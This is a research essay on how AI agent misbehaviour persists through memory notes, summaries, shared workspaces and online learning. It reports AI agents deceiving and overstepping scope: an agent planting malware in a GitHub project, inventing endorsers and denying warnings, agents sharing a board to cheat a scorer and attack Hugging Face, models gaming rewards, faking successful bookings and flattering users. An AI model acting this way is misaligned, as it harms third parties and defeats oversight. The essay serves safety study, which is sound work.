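An operator can instead judge an entry by what it says. Das and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 read each note before storage and reject any that seemed designed to manipulate a later session. They also tried removing the memory tool altogether. On the 156 pairs of model and scenario for which they compared all the options, the percentage of successful runs was:

| Defense | Successful propagation |
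|---|---|
| None | 71% |
| Model audits each note | 34% |
| No memory tool | 11% |

Across all runs, auditing reduced propagation from 58 to 27 percent. It worked much better on plainly harmful goals, where the rate fell from 48 to 14 percent, than on other goals, where it fell from 68 to 40 percent. A note about copying weights to an outside computer is easy to recognize as harmful, but "Skip the billing tests; they are out of date" looks like the kind of fact an agent should save, and an auditor who sees only the note cannot check whether it is true.

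Access to outside evidence may therefore matter more than a stricter auditor. Xie and colleagues gave models a tool for correcting misleading entries and, for the advice questions, a web search to check them. With these tools, Gemini's rate of unsafe answers on the third question with biased feedback fell from 80 to 30 percent, while a prompt urging caution lowered it only to 66 percent. However, a web search couldn't verify entries about one company's billing tests, so the agent would have to run the tests and look at the code.

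Without the memory tool, agents still left notes in ordinary files, which are often shared in long-running work. Most of the drop came at the reading step, since software loads memory automatically but a successor has to come across a file while doing something else. On average, the first agent wrote the goal to a file in 13.1 of the 20 scenarios, a successor opened the file in 6.4, and the successor acted on the goal in 4.4. A scenario counted if the step occurred in at least one of eight runs.

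Das and colleagues suggest checking, just before an agent acts, whether the current task justifies the action. Such a check could stop an agent from removing a billing test during an unrelated release, no matter who wrote the note that prompted the removal or how innocent the note sounded. They also suggest training agents to treat inherited instructions as claims to reconsider. They tested neither idea, but the second resembles the remedy that worked best for Mao and colleagues, having the agent treat every note as unverified.

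An operator could also keep bad entries out of the memory by suspending updates when a series of interactions starts to look risky, as Kasneci and Kasneci recommend.

### Expiry and deletion

Expiry requires no judgment about an entry's content. If every entry in the earlier illustration expired after ten sessions, each bad session would lead to two more on average instead of 20. The agent would lose its good notes after ten sessions too, but that may do less harm than it seems. Xiong and colleagues regularly deleted records that the agent had rarely or never retrieved in the last few hundred tasks. The hospital agent's memory shrank from 1,881 records to 379, and its accuracy fell by only one percentage point.

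Deleting unused records leaves in place the bad entries that the agent reads often, which do the most harm. If the agent retrieves notes by search, deletion could still remove a note that the agent rarely has an opportunity to act on, such as the one about the off-site backup. If software loads the whole memory into every session, as in the experiments by Das and colleagues, no entry goes unused.

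Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting records that the agent had used at least five times with poor results. When they scored results against known answers, the accuracy of the agent that identified network attacks rose from 63.3 to 67.7 percent. When a model scored the results, the agent's accuracy fell from 60.7 to 53.1 percent, apparently because the model misjudged the agent's work and useful examples were deleted. The problem would be different for the customer-service agent, whose unrequested refunds get the best ratings. A rule based on ratings would first delete its examples of following policy.

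*TAME* proposes a second component that judges how each retrieved experience contributed to the outcome, considering both trustworthiness and success. It reports less misevolution with this method, and better performance on difficult mathematics problems.

Even when the right entry is deleted, its content can survive in material derived from it, as Ding and colleagues point out in their survey of always-on agents. For example, the programmer may delete the note about the billing tests after the agent has combined it with others into a general rule for handling failing tests. Rollback would undo both the entry and its later effects, but Ding and colleagues describe it as the rarest capability in the research they reviewed.

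## Long-running agents, summaries and shared files

An agent that works on one task for hours or days may fill its context window before it finishes. Whenever the software replaces the agent's history with a summary, the agent has to retain its goal to continue the task. The information that preserves this goal can also cause misbehavior to continue.

### How an aim survives a long task

Suppose the coding assistant spends three days moving a shop's billing system to new software. By the second morning, its context may contain nothing it wrote on the first evening. It then has to work out what to do next from the compaction summary, its task list, the code and its messages to colleagues or other agents.

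Summaries, task lists and code can all preserve a bad aim. A model writes a summary to let the work continue, so the goal and next steps are likely to survive, while a warning the assistant has already dismissed may be left out because it seems resolved. An unticked item such as "Remove the billing tests from the release checks" can stay on the task list for days with no reason given. A disabled test in the code looks like the normal state of the project.

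After an exchange of messages, the assistant's own claim can look like someone else's. If the assistant tells a colleague that the billing tests are out of date and she replies, "Fine, ignore them if they're out of date," the next summary may record only that she approved skipping them.

Compaction could also help by leaving out a bad reply before it does any harm. But it didn't reliably remove persona drift from the coding sessions that Ding, Yu and colleagues studied, and it seems even less likely to remove an aim, because a good summary is supposed to preserve aims.

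### From a guess to a premise

A summary can also alter the information it keeps. In a hypothetical case, a company uses an agent to test its network security. The agent comes across a server with a name like the company's but finds no proof of who owns it.

| Stage | What the agent's context contains |
|---|---|
| Original reasoning | "This server may be in scope. The name is similar, but I haven't confirmed the owner." |
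| After one compaction | "Possible further target: second server (name matches)." |
| After two compactions | "Remaining targets in scope: second server." |

Each version is a plausible shortening of the one before. By the end, even an agent that tries to stay within its limits may attack a stranger's server, because its records list the server as permitted. The agent is also unlikely to notice the mistake, because the records no longer include the words "I haven't confirmed the owner".

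Suppose that at each compaction, a guess has a 70 percent chance of staying marked as uncertain, a 20 percent chance of being restated as fact and a 10 percent chance of being dropped, and that a guess restated as fact stays that way. After five compactions, there is a 55 percent chance that the guess is stated as fact, a 28 percent chance that it is gone and a 17 percent chance that it is still marked as uncertain. In the long run, two thirds of such guesses end up stated as fact. If a summarizer preserved the uncertainty 90 percent of the time and the other two outcomes stayed in the same proportion, the same share would end up stated as fact, but more slowly. The agent would still need to check the guess before the summary stopped marking it as uncertain.

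### The AISI incident of July 2026

An agent made a similar mistake about scope, involving real people, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well models could break into simulated company networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs across seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

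The actions came mainly from one Mythos 5 agent during a single sustained line of activity. Unable to get into the simulated network, the agent searched GitHub, a public site where programmers share code, and found a project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. It had little evidence for this connection. According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a company blog post interpreting the technical report, the project's name contained a keyword from the test, and another developer's email address shared a term with the simulated network's records.

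The agent then proposed a change to the project that contained malicious code, and invented other people to vouch for it. When a member of the public warned that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and edited its earlier posts to look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the change. A diagram from AISI's technical report, described by Willison (2026), shows these events on a 34.5-hour timeline.

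In AISI's test, misdirected aims persisted through several compactions, and the summaries may have carried incorrect assumptions forward. If a summary listed the project as part of the exercise, the agent would have had little reason to question that later.

But a false premise can also persist when no summary carries it forward. In a separate incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 repeatedly stated in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. A model with that tendency might reach the same false conclusion again after every compaction. AISI is also unsure how far its agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

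### Why the clustering matters

The Record reports that AISI reviewed more than 212,000 messages from the 122 runs, which works out to about one unsanctioned action per 11,000 messages. That rate is close to that of a model that misbehaves once in 10,000 outputs, but Mythos 5's actions were more clustered than random misbehavior would be. Its 17 actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs, whereas a random distribution would have spread them across about 14.

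The content of the actions is better evidence of persistence than these numbers, because longer runs gave the agent more opportunities to misbehave. Many of the later actions supported earlier ones, which had made further deception useful. A fake endorsement needs a proposed change to endorse, and the agent had no malware warning to deny until it had planted the malware. An agent can persist in this way by pursuing the same plan, without imitating its earlier behavior, and a summary is well suited to preserving a plan.

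Because the actions were clustered, an operator could prevent many of them by stopping an agent after its first unsanctioned action. The clustering also means that a count of 19 actions greatly overstates the number of independent failures.

The incident is weaker evidence about rare misbehavior. About one in five Mythos 5 runs included at least one unsanctioned action, so misbehavior was common per run even though it was rare per message. AISI later reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this type more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

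### Other explanations for the cluster

Several conditions lasted throughout a run and could have caused one bad action after another, even if no action influenced the next:

- The task was very hard. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models toward more transgressive solutions.
- In a number of runs, AISI had given the agent the wrong instructions by mistake, which made the task seem impossible to solve within its limits.
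- Agents had open access to the internet, and AISI had turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under these conditions.
- The test's instructions encouraged persistence. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) quotes the line "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work."

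The wrong instructions can't fully explain this behavior, since AISI also found it in runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the task as intended. Internet access alone can't explain it either, because 34 Mythos 5 runs included no unsanctioned action. But those runs may have differed in other ways, such as which of the two simulated networks they used, so they don't show that an earlier output caused the unsanctioned actions in other runs.

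AISI could run the forking test in a closed simulation, starting just before the agent decided that the GitHub project was part of the exercise. A simpler experiment would change only one line of a later summary, from "this project is part of the exercise" to "this project may be part of the exercise; unconfirmed." If the agent attacked far less often with the edited summary, the lost doubt had mattered. If it attacked equally often with both, the task or the model's own inclinations would be a better explanation.

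### Controlled experiments on goal drift

In more controlled tests with simpler tasks, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from the goal its operator gave it. Models managed a fictional firm's investments over a series of simulated quarters. The system prompt might tell the agent to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio, while it received emails and news stories pressing it to pursue profit.

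For each run, the researchers compared the share of the budget that the agent put into stocks that fitted its goal with the share in a baseline run without pressure:

drift = baseline share − share in the test

If the agent put 80 percent into suitable stocks in the baseline and 60 percent under pressure, its score was 0.2. If the share rose, the score was zero.

In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue profit as a temporary goal and then switch to reducing emissions. All the models were worse at selling unsuitable stocks they already held than at avoiding new ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only by failing to sell. It scored zero for drift in its purchases in all 240 runs, even when it had pursued profit for 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters.

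Sonnet didn't hold its goal in every setting, though. When the prompt merely stated that its goal was profit, its drift score under pressure was above 0.9. Adding to the prompt that profit was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly.

Arike and colleagues then tried to separate the effect of context length from that of the agent's record. When they replaced the whole profit-seeking phase with a single token repeated to the same total length, drift was usually much lower. When they instead replaced the agent's replies and tool calls with random text, drift grew with the number of replaced turns. They concluded that agents tend to continue the pattern in their context, but called this evidence only suggestive. A model may also fail for other reasons when random text replaces many of its replies.

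### Inherited drift

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the investment test with newer models. When the agents had to pursue profit for 30 quarters under pressure to reduce emissions, every model except GPT-4o mini kept to that goal, with only minor fluctuations.

The researchers then took a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and asked other models to continue it for 10 more quarters. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had kept to the goal on their own, but generally drifted further when continuing this run. With reasoning turned on, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to carry it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently kept to the goal. In another version, models took over after GPT-4o mini had failed to switch goals, and only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered after a long first phase.

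Each new model inherited an investment portfolio as well as a conversation history. In the version with the long first phase, most of the models put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones that GPT-4o mini had left. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions required the agent to reinvest the entire budget. This behavior suggests that a model can stop following a bad example without correcting its effects. For instance, a new coding agent might write sound code but not re-enable the tests its predecessor disabled.

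These results may depend heavily on the details of the inherited record. All the models that took over after pressure continued the same GPT-4o mini run. In a hospital simulation where agents ranked patients in a waiting line, only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably after taking over from GPT-4o mini under pressure.

In another experiment, models continued from their own history. Each agent pursued profit for 15 quarters, then the researchers changed the goal in its original system prompt to reducing emissions, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. Sonnet with reasoning usually switched to the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably did. Because the agents had done nothing wrong in the first phase, the experiment shows that agents can keep pursuing a goal after the instruction for it is gone, but not how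 misconduct persists.

Goal drift is not always bad. In the hospital simulation, the assigned goal was to put insured patients first, and drifting meant prioritizing the sickest. Resisting drift makes an agent safer only if its current goal is acceptable, and Menon and colleagues point out that it may also make the agent harder to correct.

### The Hugging Face message board

In those experiments, researchers handed one agent's history to another. In a separate incident in July 2026, OpenAI's agents found each other's notes themselves. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a set of security exercises and intended each to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them used a shared software store as an unsanctioned message board, where they left more than 70,000 messages and files. About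 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.)

Many of the agents had exercises that were accidentally impossible, so they shared a lasting reason to cheat. But the board also let later agents start from what earlier ones had written. Within hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined. Many others came from groups that OpenAI launched two or three days later.

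The most important thing later agents inherited seems to have been the early agents' mistaken belief that the scoring software would check how agents obtained their answers. The early agents had found a way to produce the correct answers without doing the exercises, but they had inferred from a research paper about the exercises that there would be such a check. METR understands that OpenAI had not built one.

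About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same exercise as the board's founder. The founder gave it a dossier of research on cheating and told it that the scorer was strict about methods. The new agent later assigned work to hundreds of agents that were looking for ways to deceive or tamper with the scorer. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received tasks that traced back to the new agent.

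The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and the agents seem to have carried it out mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Without the mistaken belief, they would probably still have cheated, but they would have had much less reason to attack another company. They made the same error as the hypothetical security agent on a much larger scale, except that the doubt was lost in messages between agents instead of in a summary.

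METR had to rely heavily on AI tools to analyze the transcripts, which it describes as often unreliable tools. Its account also doesn't include results from the same agents and exercises without the board, which would be needed to measure the board's effect.

A shared board could spread corrections just as quickly. The agents did warn newcomers, but about seeing a ready-made answer, which they thought would disqualify them. METR also found agents that recognized the attack as out of scope and joined anyway, so a reminder of the rules might not have been enough.

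The agents in AISI's test shared material too. One left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Another message to the next agent was disguised as an automatic notice and falsely stated that the malicious change had been approved. These notes were outside any memory the operator had set up, as were the ordinary files that agents without a memory tool used in the experiments by Das and colleagues.

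### What counts as one instance

Two sessions that draw on the same memory count as one instance for questions of persistence. By that logic, the 1,200 agents were one instance while they used the board. That seems odd, because they worked on different exercises, ran on more than one model and didn't all join the attack. But treating them as 1,200 separate instances would count one spreading episode as about 700 independent lapses.

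Suppose 100 agents working separately each have a 0.01 percent chance of going wrong on a given day. If they instead share a workspace and all follow any bad plan that appears there, each agent's risk rises to about 1 percent, because any of the 100 could introduce one. Tests of single agents would measure only the lower figure. Real agents won't follow every bad plan, so the actual increase would be smaller.

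Recovery also differs for a group of agents. When one agent finishes or an operator stops it, its episode ends, but its notes can lead the next agent to take up the same bad plan. The relevant recovery rate is therefore the probability that no agent in the workspace is still acting on the plan and nothing left there would restart it.

The forking test suggests what to count as one instance. If an experimenter copied only one agent and let both copies use the same message board, messages from one branch would reach the other and spoil the comparison, so the experimenter would have to copy the board and all the agents that used it. A workable rule is to count a shared workspace and all the agents that regularly read and write in it as one instance. This rule covers the message board but generally not the public web.

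Under this definition, an instance can include models from different companies. Chaos Labs reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took over a GitHub account that a Mythos 5 agent had created in a separate run. As with saved memory, replacing one model might not stop such an episode. Clearing the workspace might not be enough either, because agents that are still running could rewrite the same plan from their own contexts. AISI stopped all the runs and then worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind.

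## Learning from live users as the limiting case

Online learning updates a model's weights from its live interactions while it is in use. Its effects are harder to remove than those of AISI's agents, which AISI could stop and whose posts GitHub could remove. Suppose the coding assistant's developer uses online learning, and the programmer, pleased that the build now passes, gives a thumbs-up to the reply that called the billing tests out of date. Closing the chat and deleting every memory entry would not undo the resulting change in the weights. Online learning is the limiting case of kept state because the output persists only as a change in the model's probabilities.

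### Whose weights change

A developer can give each user a private set of weights, usually an adapter (a small add-on to a shared model), and update it from that user's feedback alone. The developer can also pool everyone's feedback and update one shared model every few hours, or collect feedback for weeks or months and use it to train the next release. Periodic retraining isn't strictly online learning, since the weights stay fixed between releases, but the feedback has the same kind of effect after a delay.

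What counts as one instance depends on whether the updated weights are private to each user or shared. Private weights work like a private memory, so one user's sessions form one instance. With shared updates, every conversation uses the weights and helps change them, so the whole service is one instance under the rule for shared workspaces. To run the forking test, an experimenter would have to train one copy of the model with the bad output and another without it, then compare how they behave with many users.

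### How reward changes a rare output

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the basic method. The company has the model write responses, rates them, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

Take the compliment about a rare gift for reading markets, and let p be the chance that the assistant gives it in reply to a question about money. A reply earns a reward of 1 if the user likes it and 0 otherwise. R is the average reward for the compliment, and S is the average for all other replies. In the simplest version of the method, the log odds of the compliment, log(p/(1 − p)), change on average by this amount per reply:

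η × p(1 − p) × (R − S)

The developer chooses the step size, η. The compliment becomes more common if users like it more than the alternatives, and less common if they like it less. When p is small, the change is also proportional to p, because training can reward or penalize only what the model produces.

Suppose η is 0.01, and users like 80 percent of compliments and 50 percent of other replies. For comparison, suppose another model starts with the same small chance of insulting the user, and users like none of the insults.

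| Replies so far | Chance of the compliment | Chance of the insult |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3.0 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 3.3 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 27,000 |
| 3.34 million | 1 in 2 | 1 in 27,000 |

The compliment takes three million replies to become ten times as common, but then only about 340,000 more to reach half of all replies. The insult disappears very slowly because it rarely appears, so training rarely penalizes it. If it had started at 10 percent of replies, it would have fallen to 0.1 percent within about 200,000 replies.

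A single accidental compliment has almost no effect. If the user likes it, the chance of another rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 9,900, or one extra compliment per million replies. The rate keeps growing because users consistently prefer replies with compliments.

Real models could change much faster than this, because training on one reply also affects similar ones. If users reward ordinary praise, which is common, extravagant praise may become more likely before anyone has rated an example of it.

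### What is known about Tay

Tay is the usual example of a chatbot corrupted by online learning. Microsoft gave it the persona of a teenage girl and released it on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Tay was soon posting racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. In the common account, given in the Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016), Tay first repeated what trolls told it and then learned to produce offensive remarks without prompting.

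Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, reported that Tay would repeat any text after the command "repeat after me", which doesn't require learning. The evidence that Tay learned from users comes mostly from Microsoft's general descriptions. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, and said in a statement quoted by Ingram (2016), "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate."

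Neither statement explains what changed inside the system. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) says a coordinated attack exploited a vulnerability, but it doesn't identify the vulnerability or describe how Tay learned. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay went from parroting users to generating offensive tweets of its own. That could have happened without any update if Tay was responding to earlier messages in the same conversation or drawing on its original training data. The blogger Smerity considered that data Tay's major flaw, even if Tay never learned from its conversations.

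Microsoft could have determined whether Tay learned from its users by checking if new users with harmless questions got worse replies in the evening than in the morning. But even if Tay did learn, it seems to have learned mainly from what hostile users wrote, which is different from a model's own rare output becoming more common.

### Training on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests the question more closely. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that almost always behaved well in most of their test situations because of its safety training. Other models played the users and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the cycle.

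The model could find better-rated behavior only by random sampling, but it still learned harmful behavior within a few rounds. In one situation, the assistant tried to book a trip for the user, but the booking tool failed. Simulated users couldn't see the failed call and tended to rate the assistant badly if it mentioned the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal.

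When only 2 percent of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from cues in the conversation, and it gave them that encouragement while behaving properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

Adding general safety examples to the training data improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up 75 percent of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often worked better. In the booking case, though, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but began talking users out of making them, which is harder to detect.

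The experiment shows that training on approval can bring out behavior that was rare at the start. It is weak evidence of how often this would happen in practice, because the researchers picked situations where they expected trouble and wrote the simulated users' preferences themselves.

Less than six months later, OpenAI encountered a milder version with real users. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal and changed how the model used memory and newer data.

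Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI also saw cases where saved memory made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

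This was periodic retraining, and nothing suggests that it began with a single chance compliment. It fits the case in the formula where R is greater than S for many users. OpenAI's published account doesn't include a version of the model trained without the ratings, so how much the ratings contributed remains uncertain.

### Systems that update during use

Cursor's method, which Jackson and colleagues described in March 2026, is much closer to online learning in the strict sense. Each five-hour cycle collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with Composer and turns their reactions into rewards. Cursor then adjusts the weights, tests the new version for significant regressions and deploys it if the results are good. In live comparisons using Composer 1.5, edits by the updated model stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up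 messages. (Composer 2 and 2.5 have since succeeded that model, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.)

Jackson and colleagues also describe two cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a better score without doing what its developer wanted. In one, Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail a task, because the failure then never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as bad examples.

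In the formula, the broken call received zero reward and the alternative received a negative reward, so an output can become more common even if no user ever rewards it.

In the other, subtler case, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a question instead. Composer began to ask more questions and make fewer edits. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward. Without that change, the editing rate would have dropped steeply.

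*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes much smaller updates, training a personal agent after every 16 samples. A judge model reads the user's next message and rates the agent's previous reply as good, bad or neutral. If the message contains a useful correction, the judge also turns it into a hint. Training then moves the agent toward what it would likely have written with the hint.

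The researchers tested the system with three simulated users who never stated their preferences in the first message of a session. A student wanted homework that didn't look as if AI had written it, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The table shows the average number of sessions each method needed before the agent's first reply suited the user three times in a row.

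| Method | Each user trained separately | All three trained together |
|---|---|---|
| Weight updates | 15.0 | 10.3 |
| Mem0, a memory system | 15.1 | 14.5 |
| Cognee, a memory system | 15.1 | 14.9 |

Weight updates adapted to a single user about as quickly as saved notes did, which suggests that a private set of weights could pick up a bad preference just as quickly. Joint training was faster, but it also taught the weights serving the teacher to help a student hide the use of AI.

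The system limits how far a single correction can move the model's probabilities, which keeps training stable but doesn't check whether the correction was good. Wang and colleagues warn that misleading corrections and malicious instructions could poison the model, and that personalized weights may contain private information. They call for stronger filtering of the training data.

### Whether other users dilute a bad output

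The number of samples in each update supports the argument that pooling protects against accidents. One sample makes up a sixteenth of an OpenClaw-RL training step. Cursor uses several billion tokens per cycle, which would be several million replies at 1,000 tokens each.

Pooling users' feedback weakens the effect of each response but spreads it to every user. Suppose one liked compliment raises the odds of another by 1 percent for a user with private weights. If 1,000 users share a model that averages their feedback, the odds rise by only 0.001 percent, but for all 1,000 users. The expected total number of extra compliments is the same.

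Pooling feedback across users helps mainly by averaging out chance. If each user has a private copy of the weights, a few impulsive ratings could start a habit that nobody else's feedback would correct. In a shared model, the habit spreads only if enough people reward it, so pooling is a good defense against a one-in-10,000 output that most users dislike.

Pooling feedback across users does little to protect against a preference that many of them share, as the GPT-4o update showed. It may not protect small groups either, since a model can learn to misbehave only with those users. The share of feedback that is bad can also be a misleading guide to its effect. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that in small open models, the effect of bad ratings depended mainly on their absolute number, although it was often much weaker in open-ended answers.

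### Testing and rolling back an update

One advantage of weights over other kinds of stored state is that a developer who saves every version can restore a complete copy from before the mistake without first finding the bad output. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, to reduce the harm, and the next day began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

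Tests should ideally have stopped the update earlier. Results from OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before launch and decided to trust the positive results. User approval was a particularly bad check because the model's problem was pleasing people too much. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy and treat behavior problems as reasons to block a launch.

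Rare behavior would be harder to catch. If an update raised the chance of a bad reply from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, a test with 1,000 replies would still produce no bad ones 37 percent of the time. If each user had private weights, a developer with a million users would also have a million versions to test. Williams and colleagues expect the problems they found to get worse with user-specific adapters.

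Frequent updates also make it harder to roll back a model without losing improvements. At one update every five hours, a developer who takes a week to notice a problem could have released more than 30 newer versions by then. Rolling back would discard their improvements too, unless the developer could retrain them without the harmful feedback.

A rollback also doesn't remove what the model has already written. If the investor's assistant had saved its note about her rare gift during the weekend of the sycophantic update, the older model would still have read it on Wednesday. To undo the whole effect, a developer would have to find memory entries, summaries and files from the affected period, and keep conversations from that period out of later training.

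### Whether feedback removes misbehavior

The strongest reason to train on live use is that users object to bad replies. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users with work to do are less forgiving than a simulated test, so each reward hack becomes a kind of bug report. The drop in dissatisfied messages supports this. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) explores the more ambitious idea that ordinary conversations could improve a model's general alignment as well as adapt it to individuals.

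But feedback can penalize only what users notice in time. Composer's users usually respond within an hour of an edit. The programmer might approve the advice to skip the billing tests as soon as the build passes, weeks before customers find errors on their bills. Checking whether an edit stays in the code gives users longer to object, but an edit with a hidden fault can also stay.

OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction might help with such delays. Longer tasks might also help because users would judge a finished result instead of a single edit, but Cursor would then receive feedback less often.

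Rare misconduct that users don't notice is the hardest case, because it seldom comes up in training and may be rewarded when it does. The developer then has to find examples and penalize them directly, as Cursor did with the broken tool calls.

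## Measuring how risk changes with conversation length

A developer looking for rare misconduct has to decide whether to test many short conversations or fewer long ones. The best choice depends on how risk changes with length, and the claim that long conversations are riskier can mean several things. Each turn may be riskier than the last. A longer conversation may simply give the model more chances to misbehave. Or a model that has started misbehaving may continue, so that bad replies are concentrated toward the end.

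### Hazard, cumulative risk and continuation

Let T be the turn at which an instance first misbehaves. The hazard at turn t is the chance that the first bad turn comes at t, given that every earlier turn was good:

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

The cumulative risk, F(t), is the chance of at least one bad turn by turn t. To avoid one, an instance has to get through every turn, so

F(t) = 1 − (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

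Continuation is the chance that a turn is bad given that the previous turn was bad. In the two-state chain, the hazard equals the onset rate at every turn, and continuation equals 1 minus the recovery rate.

A user needs the hazard to decide whether to trust the fiftieth reply of a chat that has gone well so far. A company that expects 50-turn chats needs the cumulative risk. An operator needs the continuation rate to decide whether to stop an agent after its first bad action.

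Many safety tests instead report the share of replies at a given turn that are bad. This share combines misbehavior that starts at that turn with misbehavior that continues from an earlier one. The table shows the effect in a two-state chain with an onset rate of 0.02 and a recovery rate of 0.05.

| Turn | Hazard | At least one bad turn so far | Replies at this turn that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
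| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 2% | 18% | 15% |
| 50 | 2% | 64% | 28% |

A conversation with no misbehavior through turn 50 has the same risk at its next turn as a new conversation, so the last column does not show that the assistant becomes more dangerous the longer it talks.

### Reading a published safety curve

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open models with two harmful requests, one for specialized medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and a safety classifier labeled every reply. Depending on the model and request, 85 to 100 percent of first replies were safe, compared with 38 to 61 percent of sixth replies and 15 to 44 percent of fifty-first replies.

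The conversations continued after the first unsafe reply, so these figures are shares of replies, not hazards. With the medical request, Google's Gemma 4 gave a safe reply 85 percent of the time at the first reply, 38 percent at the sixth and 15 percent at the fifty-first. A constant hazard of 15 percent with no recovery would fit the first two figures, since 0.85⁶ is about 0.38, but it would leave practically no safe replies by the fifty-first. So either the hazard fell among conversations that had stayed safe, or some conversations returned to safe replies after an unsafe one.

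However, in four of the six combinations of model and request, nearly all first replies were safe, but 39 to 57 percent of sixth replies were unsafe, so the hazard must have risen early in those conversations.

The user's persistence is an obvious cause of the unsafe replies, but Salmani and Lewis argue that the conversation history also contributed. As the conversations went on, the classifier generally rated more of the user's messages as safe, yet the assistant's replies kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that a harmless-looking message can still pursue a harmful goal. Users also have less need to be explicit once the assistant is complying, so the unsafe replies may have led to the milder messages.

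*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, reports that the median safety score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third. If later questions are more adversarial than earlier ones, some of that fall would occur even if each question were asked in a fresh conversation.

### Why ordinary chat logs mislead

A developer could instead count bad replies at each turn number in real logs, but the chats that reach turn 50 are not a random sample of all chats. Someone who sends 50 messages may be debugging a large program or pursuing a theory about faster-than-light travel, while someone who sends two may want a recipe. A difference in bad replies between turn 2 and turn 50 could therefore come entirely from differences in the people and topics.

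Users also leave when replies are bad. Suppose an assistant has a 2 percent chance of going wrong at each turn and never recovers once it does. By turn 50, 64 percent of conversations would have gone wrong if everyone stayed. If 30 percent of users leave after each bad reply and nobody leaves after a good one, only about 7 percent of the conversations still running at turn 50 have gone wrong. Estimating the risk from those remaining conversations would understate it, an error called survivorship bias.

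The bias can also make risk late in a conversation look too high. In the chat logs of delusional users that Moore and colleagues studied, conversations lasted longer after romantic messages. If harmful replies keep some people talking, bad conversations will be overrepresented among those that reach late turns.

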